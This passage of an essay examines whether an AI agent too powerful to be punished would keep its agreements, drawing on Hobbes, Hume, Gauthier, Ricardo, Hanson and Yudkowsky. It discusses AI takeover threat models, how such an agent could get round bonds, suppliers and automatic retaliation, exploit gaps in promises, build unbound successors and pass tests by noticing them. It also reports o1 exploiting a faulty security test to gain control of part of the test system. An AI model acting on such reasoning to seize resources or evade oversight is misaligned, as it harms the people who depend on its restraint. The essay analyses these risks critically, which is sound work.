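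A bond is property that an agent forfeits if it breaks the rules. If a breach would gain the agent 10 and others would detect it half the time, the bond must be worth more than 20 to deter it. Bonds could work well against limited breaches, such as stealing data, because the agent expects to get its property back if it behaves. They work badly against a takeover, because an agent that conquers the people holding its bond can take it back. Something would have to destroy the property before the agent reached it, and an agent that accepted this arrangement could lose everything through a false alarm.

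The agent would also worry that the holders might keep the bond without good reason. Requiring seven of ten holders to agree before seizing it would protect the agent from one dishonest or mistaken holder, but the agent could then avoid punishment by bribing or threatening four of them. As the agent grew, it would gain more from a breach, so the others would have to ask for a larger bond each year while having less power to insist on one.

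### Parts that others make

An agent that buys chips from others is already vulnerable to them. It accepts this because buying is cheaper than making everything itself, so nobody has to persuade it to give its suppliers leverage. The suppliers can deter it by threatening to stop deliveries, provided they can afford to lose their best customer.

The suppliers' threat is only as strong as the shortage it would cause. If the agent has enough spare chips for one year and needs four years to build its own factory, it would be short of chips for three years. If it stores enough chips for three years and its AI cuts the building time to two, there would be no shortage. Both changes could look like ordinary business, so the suppliers might not realise that their threat had stopped working.

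A weaker party that supplies the agent's chips could design them to shut down unless the supplier regularly renews their permission to run, but an agent with a large technical lead might find a way around that. This dependence also exposes the agent to accidents in the supply chain. An earthquake at a crucial factory could cause the same shortage as a deliberate embargo, and the agent might respond as if somebody had attacked it.

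### Automatic retaliation

A weaker party doesn't need the stronger agent's permission to build a machine that retaliates automatically. The Soviet Union developed one, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Such a machine makes retaliation more likely because the attacker can no longer prevent it by killing the people who would order it, or hope that they will lose their nerve.

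The machine deters only an attacker that knows about it, but publishing its details makes it easier to disable. A far stronger agent might feed false readings to its sensors. The agent could also take over so gradually that no single step met the conditions for a launch. If the weaker party made the machine sensitive enough to respond to small steps, it would also launch on more false alarms.

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A fully automatic system that relied on the same satellites might have started a nuclear war. Better AI could reduce such errors, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) notes that it could also help warning systems detect real attacks they would otherwise miss. But Rendall and colleagues report a warning that an AI programmed to expect rational opponents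 might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that officials on both sides avoided.

Automation could also help an aggressor. War on the Rocks describes a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia or Poland and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. NATO might normally doubt such a threat, because carrying it out would be suicidal, but it might believe the threat if a computer would carry it out and nobody could stop it.

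The United States, China, Britain and France have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But nuclear states have not agreed on what keeping a "human in the loop" means or how to enforce it, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

Britain has a slower alternative. Each of its missile submarines carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens only after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may or may not order retaliation. The commander has time to verify the attack because the submarine is safe while nobody can find it. If AI made submarines easy to find, Britain would lose that time, and a machine that fires at once would look much more attractive.

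## Would an agent that nobody can punish keep its agreements?

Suppose that the tenth trader makes all its own parts, that no weapon can seriously harm it, and that the other nine together can't defeat it. Years ago it promised to stay out of their computers and leave their property alone. The others can no longer punish it for breaking that promise, so it needs some other reason to keep its word.

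### Justice among equals

The classic account of why people keep agreements assumes that nobody is too strong to be punished. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or with the help of others. Nobody is safe alone, and fear gives each person a reason to overpower others before they attack. To escape this, people give up the right to take whatever they can and obey a common ruler, who punishes anyone who breaks an agreement.

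A being without equals has no reason to join such a contract. In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes writes that a man with irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion. Hobbes was explaining God's authority, but the argument would apply equally well to a powerful enough AI.

The tenth trader, however, made its promise while it was still weak. Hobbes discusses a similar case in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, where a character called the Fool asks why people should keep an agreement when they would gain by breaking it, particularly if breaking it would make them too powerful to fear others. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive without allies, and that others would ally with a known promise-breaker only by mistake. He adds that seizing power by treachery is unreasonable because nobody can expect it to succeed and because it teaches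 others to try the same. These are good reasons for one of ten equal traders to keep its promise, but a trader that needs no allies and is almost certain to win could accept them all and still agree with the Fool.

A century later, David Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagined rational creatures so weak in body and mind that they could never make people feel the effects of their resentment. People would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice, and the creatures could have no property: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Hume thought justice existed because it was useful, and a party that suffers nothing by ignoring rules of property has no use for them. In earlier work, Hume had named only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions for justice. *Hume on Resentment* (1980) describes rough equality as a third condition he added later.

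Gentle treatment can greatly benefit the weaker party, as it does many pet dogs, but Hume's own example shows that it is unreliable. Europeans felt so superior to Native Americans that they came to see them as creatures too weak to be owed justice, and they abandoned humane treatment along with justice. The stronger party also decides for itself who falls into this category.

The philosopher David Gauthier developed the most complete modern theory of this type in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He argues that self-interested people do best if they become the sort of people who keep agreements with others of the same sort. Suppose two agents get 3 each if both keep an agreement and 1 each if neither does, while an agent that cheats an honest partner gets 4. If honest agents always recognise one another, and recognise a cheat with probability r, they get 3 while a cheat among them gets 4 − 3r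 on average. Honest agents therefore do better than cheats if they recognise cheats more than a third of the time.

Now suppose one agent is strong enough to get 10 by taking what it wants. Even if the others know exactly what it is like, it loses nothing when they refuse to deal with it. Gauthier also requires a fair starting point, in which nobody has gained by making others worse off, so that everyone will keep the agreements they make. That matters little to an agent that doesn't need the others to keep theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, theories of this kind make it irrational to treat truly powerless people as equals.

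Many philosophers regard that as a reason to reject such theories. John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon, who follow Immanuel Kant, hold that moral principles must be justifiable to everyone, strong or weak. Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum object that theories of mutual advantage leave out severely disabled people, who may have little to trade and no means of threatening anyone. On these views, a dominant AI that seized everyone's property would act unjustly, like an adult who robs a child.

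Some defenders of mutual advantage try to extend its protection to the weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example in which Bob refuses to make an agreement with Jane unless she accepts duties towards his dog. An AI that cared about people could protect them in the same way, by refusing to work with other AIs unless they respected people. But this works only if the other AIs want its cooperation, and a dominant agent can do without anyone's.

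The critics may well be right about what a dominant agent would owe to weaker ones, but it might not act accordingly, since an agent can understand that an act is unjust and not care. The philosopher Jean Hampton doubted that self-interest would lead even equals to keep their agreements unless they already had some inclination to be moral.

### Trading and taking

An agent with no such inclination might still leave others alone because it gains from trading with them. The economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

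Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives an example with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its lead is larger in buns, so it makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. The trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

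The Foresight Institute hopes that people and AIs can trade on this basis. AIs may eventually outdo people at everything, but they could still gain by cooperating if people contribute anything to their goals. The institute also expects two kinds of mind with very different histories to have a lot to offer each other. It would rather strengthen people's position, perhaps with new technology for the brain, than try to keep AIs weak.

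Ricardo's principle compares trading with not trading. It doesn't compare trading with taking. Suppose Sylvania's fields would save Freedonia 5 hours of work, and conquering them would cost it the equivalent of 2. Conquest then gains Freedonia 3 hours, whereas trade gains it only 1. In general, taking pays better than trading when

R > T + C

where R is what the resources are worth to the stronger party, T is what it would have gained from trade, and C is the cost of taking them. If Sylvania's defences raised C to 6 hours, Freedonia would do better to trade.

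As an agent's lead grows, seizing others' resources becomes easier because they are less able to resist. Trade may also become less valuable to the agent as it learns to make easily what it used to buy. The resources it could seize may become more valuable to it if it gets more out of land and energy than their owners do. A patient agent would prefer trade worth 1 every year to a one-time gain of 5, but seized land and sunlight also keep producing every year, so patience doesn't necessarily help the weaker side.

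Trade may not keep the weaker party alive. Suppose a person's work is worth $10 a day to an AI, while the land and energy that support that person could produce $50 a day if machines used them. The AI can still find a job at which the person is relatively good, but it has no reason to pay them enough to live on. Yudkowsky compares this to horses, many of which were sent to glue factories after cars replaced them.

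An agent is more likely to trade for something that force would destroy. If it wants original ideas or willing help, for example, it may get less of them from prisoners. But this protects only people who can offer such things, and only until the agent can produce them on its own.

The hope and the objection conflict less than they seem to. The Foresight Institute says that an AI's desire for more resources is harmless when it can get them only through voluntary cooperation, and becomes a problem when it can use force. In the formula, that means C must stay high. Comparative advantage gives a strong agent a reason to trade with others rather than ignore them, but something else has to rule out conquest.

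### Half a billionth of the sun

A dominant agent might leave people alone simply because they have so little that it needs. An agent that surrounded the sun with solar panels could leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth and give up only about 0.45 billionths of the energy.

Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, then worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to hand it over. An agent that doesn't care about people at all does slightly better without the gap.

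By the same arithmetic, an agent would need to care only a little about humanity to leave the gap. If it valued humanity's survival at one billionth of everything it could do with the sun, it would gain about twice as much by leaving the gap as it would give up. Yudkowsky agrees that an agent that wanted to keep people alive could do so with few resources. All human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

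An agent that left people free would give up more than sunlight. In its early years, a growing agent would have more use for the Earth's factories and metals than later, when it had the rest of the solar system. It might also worry that people would build a rival AI, in which case it could lose far more than half a billionth of its future by leaving them free.

### A law for everyone

Robin Hanson's blog post *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) gives a different reason for restraint. If machines far more capable than people use the same law with people as they use to keep peace among themselves, robbing people would weaken a law the machines all depend on. Hanson compares people in such a world to retirees choosing a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need a country that respects their savings, whether or not its people share their values.

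This argument is strongest when there are many agents of different strengths. If ten AIs agree to rob humanity, the weakest may fear being robbed next, much as members of a winning economic bloc might. The worry is greater if there is no obvious point at which the robbing would stop. People with AI implants, copies of human minds and small AI systems might all lie between ordinary people and the strongest AIs, which would make it hard to exclude one group without threatening another.

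But a powerful group can maintain a law that protects only its own members for a long time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Charles Mills described white supremacy as a contract among white people to dominate others, and Carole Pateman gave a similar account of men's power over women. European colonists respected one another's land titles while they took land from Native Americans. If AIs can easily tell one another from people, a rule that protects only AIs from theft might be as stable as one that protects everyone.

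The strong can also change the law instead of breaking it. They could tax people's savings away, or let prices rise until the savings buy nothing. Retirees abroad face the same risk, and they usually can't vote there.

A dominant agent needs the law even less, since it has no equals to keep peace with. If the agent is a state, its members still need rules among themselves, and soldiers who watch their government break every treaty may doubt its promises to them. An AI made of copies that share the same goals doesn't have these problems. Hanson's argument is therefore a stronger reason to prevent any one agent from becoming dominant than to expect a dominant agent to restrain itself.

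### Who is left to watch?

Agents also keep promises because they want to protect their reputations. Hobbes largely makes this argument in his answer to the Fool. The Foresight Institute points out that people refuse to hire someone they believe has broken a contract, and that people feel shame partly because they imagine how others will react. It expects engineers to find it hard to build AIs that feel the consequences of wrongdoing in the same way.

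Reputation deters an agent only if somebody who knows what it did can affect it later. The nine weaker traders would certainly know what the tenth had done. They could refuse to cooperate with it, but this would hurt it only if it still wanted something they could withhold.

An agent that nobody can punish still has a reason to keep its promises to weaker agents if it plans to build a more capable successor and wants that successor to carry out its wishes. If the agent has always ignored promises to anyone weaker than itself, a successor that inherits this habit may ignore promises to the agent. However, the agent could avoid this problem by giving its successor the same goals, so that it doesn't need promises. The argument works better if the agent can't reliably control what its successors will want, but then it also has a reason not to build them.

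The agent might one day meet a stronger agent, such as an AI from another civilization, that judges others by how they treated the weak. This is very speculative, but sparing people could take so little of the agent's wealth that even a tiny chance of such a meeting matters. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a stronger agent that would reward it for sparing people by letting it keep an extra 1 per cent of its wealth. The expected gain is one part in 100 million of its wealth, or about 22 times what it would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight.

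Such small chances can cancel each other out. If the agent thinks a stranger is equally likely to reward it for wasting nothing, it has no reason to favor either course. The stranger would also have to find out what happened, and a dominant agent could rewrite every record. Living people would be better evidence than records, although the agent could keep a few alive just to make a good impression.

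### Promises made before dominance

All these reasons depend on what the agent stands to gain once it is dominant. It might instead commit itself beforehand, by becoming an agent that will keep its promises whether or not it benefits. This is close to Gauthier's idea, but an AI might be able to commit itself more thoroughly than a person can. Its developers could train it to value keeping its word, or it could alter its own program.

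A rising agent could have a selfish reason to bind itself. In the earlier example of a war at even odds between the tenth trader and the other nine, each side expects 40 per cent of the total, because fighting destroys a fifth of it. If the tenth could bind itself to leave the nine 45 per cent for good, it would keep 55 per cent, and both sides would do better than in a war. This would solve the commitment problem that can make attacking a rising power attractive.

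The nine have to verify the promise while they can still act on the result. The Foresight Institute, citing work by Andrew Critch and colleagues, suggests letting AIs check one another's code. This could work for a simple program that releases a payment when goods arrive. Checking a large AI model is much harder because its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to state "keeps its promises" precisely enough to prove it.

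The nine could also test how the AI behaves when it believes nobody can punish it. Suppose half of all such AIs are sincere and always pass, and the test exposes 90 per cent of the others. An AI that passes then has a 91 per cent chance of being sincere. If only one in ten is sincere, the chance falls to 53 per cent. A sufficiently capable AI may also realise that it is being tested, and the nine can't safely run the real experiment of giving it enough power to escape punishment.

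Even a sincere promise covers only what both sides thought to include. The Foresight Institute notes that people never write complete contracts, because listing every possible situation would be impractical, so they rely on a shared culture to fill the gaps. A dominant agent could fill those gaps however it liked. If it agreed to stay off other agents' land, the agreement might not mention sunlight, and the agent could darken the Earth with solar panels without breaking the terms.

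Training AIs to solve hard problems may make them better at finding such gaps. Yudkowsky describes a security test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a program, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model found another fault that gave it control over part of the test system, started a new copy of the program, and had it print the secret answer. This is weak evidence that AIs will break agreements, because the model had promised nothing and its task was to break in. But it shows how a persistent AI can find a route that its makers overlooked.

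A promise also has to hold when the agent changes. Yudkowsky argues that an AI content with modest results might still build an ambitious successor, because having the successor do the work would satisfy it too. An AI that had promised not to take anyone's property might likewise build one that had made no such promise. This danger is greatest if the AI only follows a rule about its own actions. If it wants people to keep their property, it has a reason to make sure its successors leave that property alone.

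A government's leaders also change, and a new leader may not feel bound by an old promise. To address this, the government could train its military AIs to refuse any order to break a treaty, and let its rivals inspect them. The rivals would then need to trust the AIs more than the leaders, and to know that the government couldn't retrain the AIs in secret.

### Values after all

The voluntary programme was meant to avoid the question of what AIs want. As long as many powers cooperate voluntarily, the Foresight Institute writes, "we need not worry about their goal structure". Once nobody can punish an agent, whether it keeps its agreements depends almost entirely on its goals. It may care about people or about keeping its word, but somebody has to give it those values before it becomes dominant.

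Supporters of the programme can reply that keeping agreements is a much smaller requirement than having a complete set of human values. People who disagree about religion, politics and the good life can still agree that an AI should stay out of their homes. An AI that kept this one promise could leave people to negotiate their other disagreements among themselves.

The opposing view is that a small value is no easier to make permanent than a large one. Developers would have to instil it reliably, and it would have to last through every later version of the agent. It might also protect very little. An agent that respected people's property but cared nothing for their welfare could let them starve on land that no longer produced enough food, if its agreements didn't require it to help.

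The Foresight Institute's view that means can turn into ends could support either answer. An AI that spends years keeping promises because it needs partners might come to value promises for their own sake. Gauthier similarly assumed that people who get used to cooperating lose the inclination to cheat, though critics have often questioned this. An AI that keeps its promises only under supervision might instead learn to be careful about who is watching.
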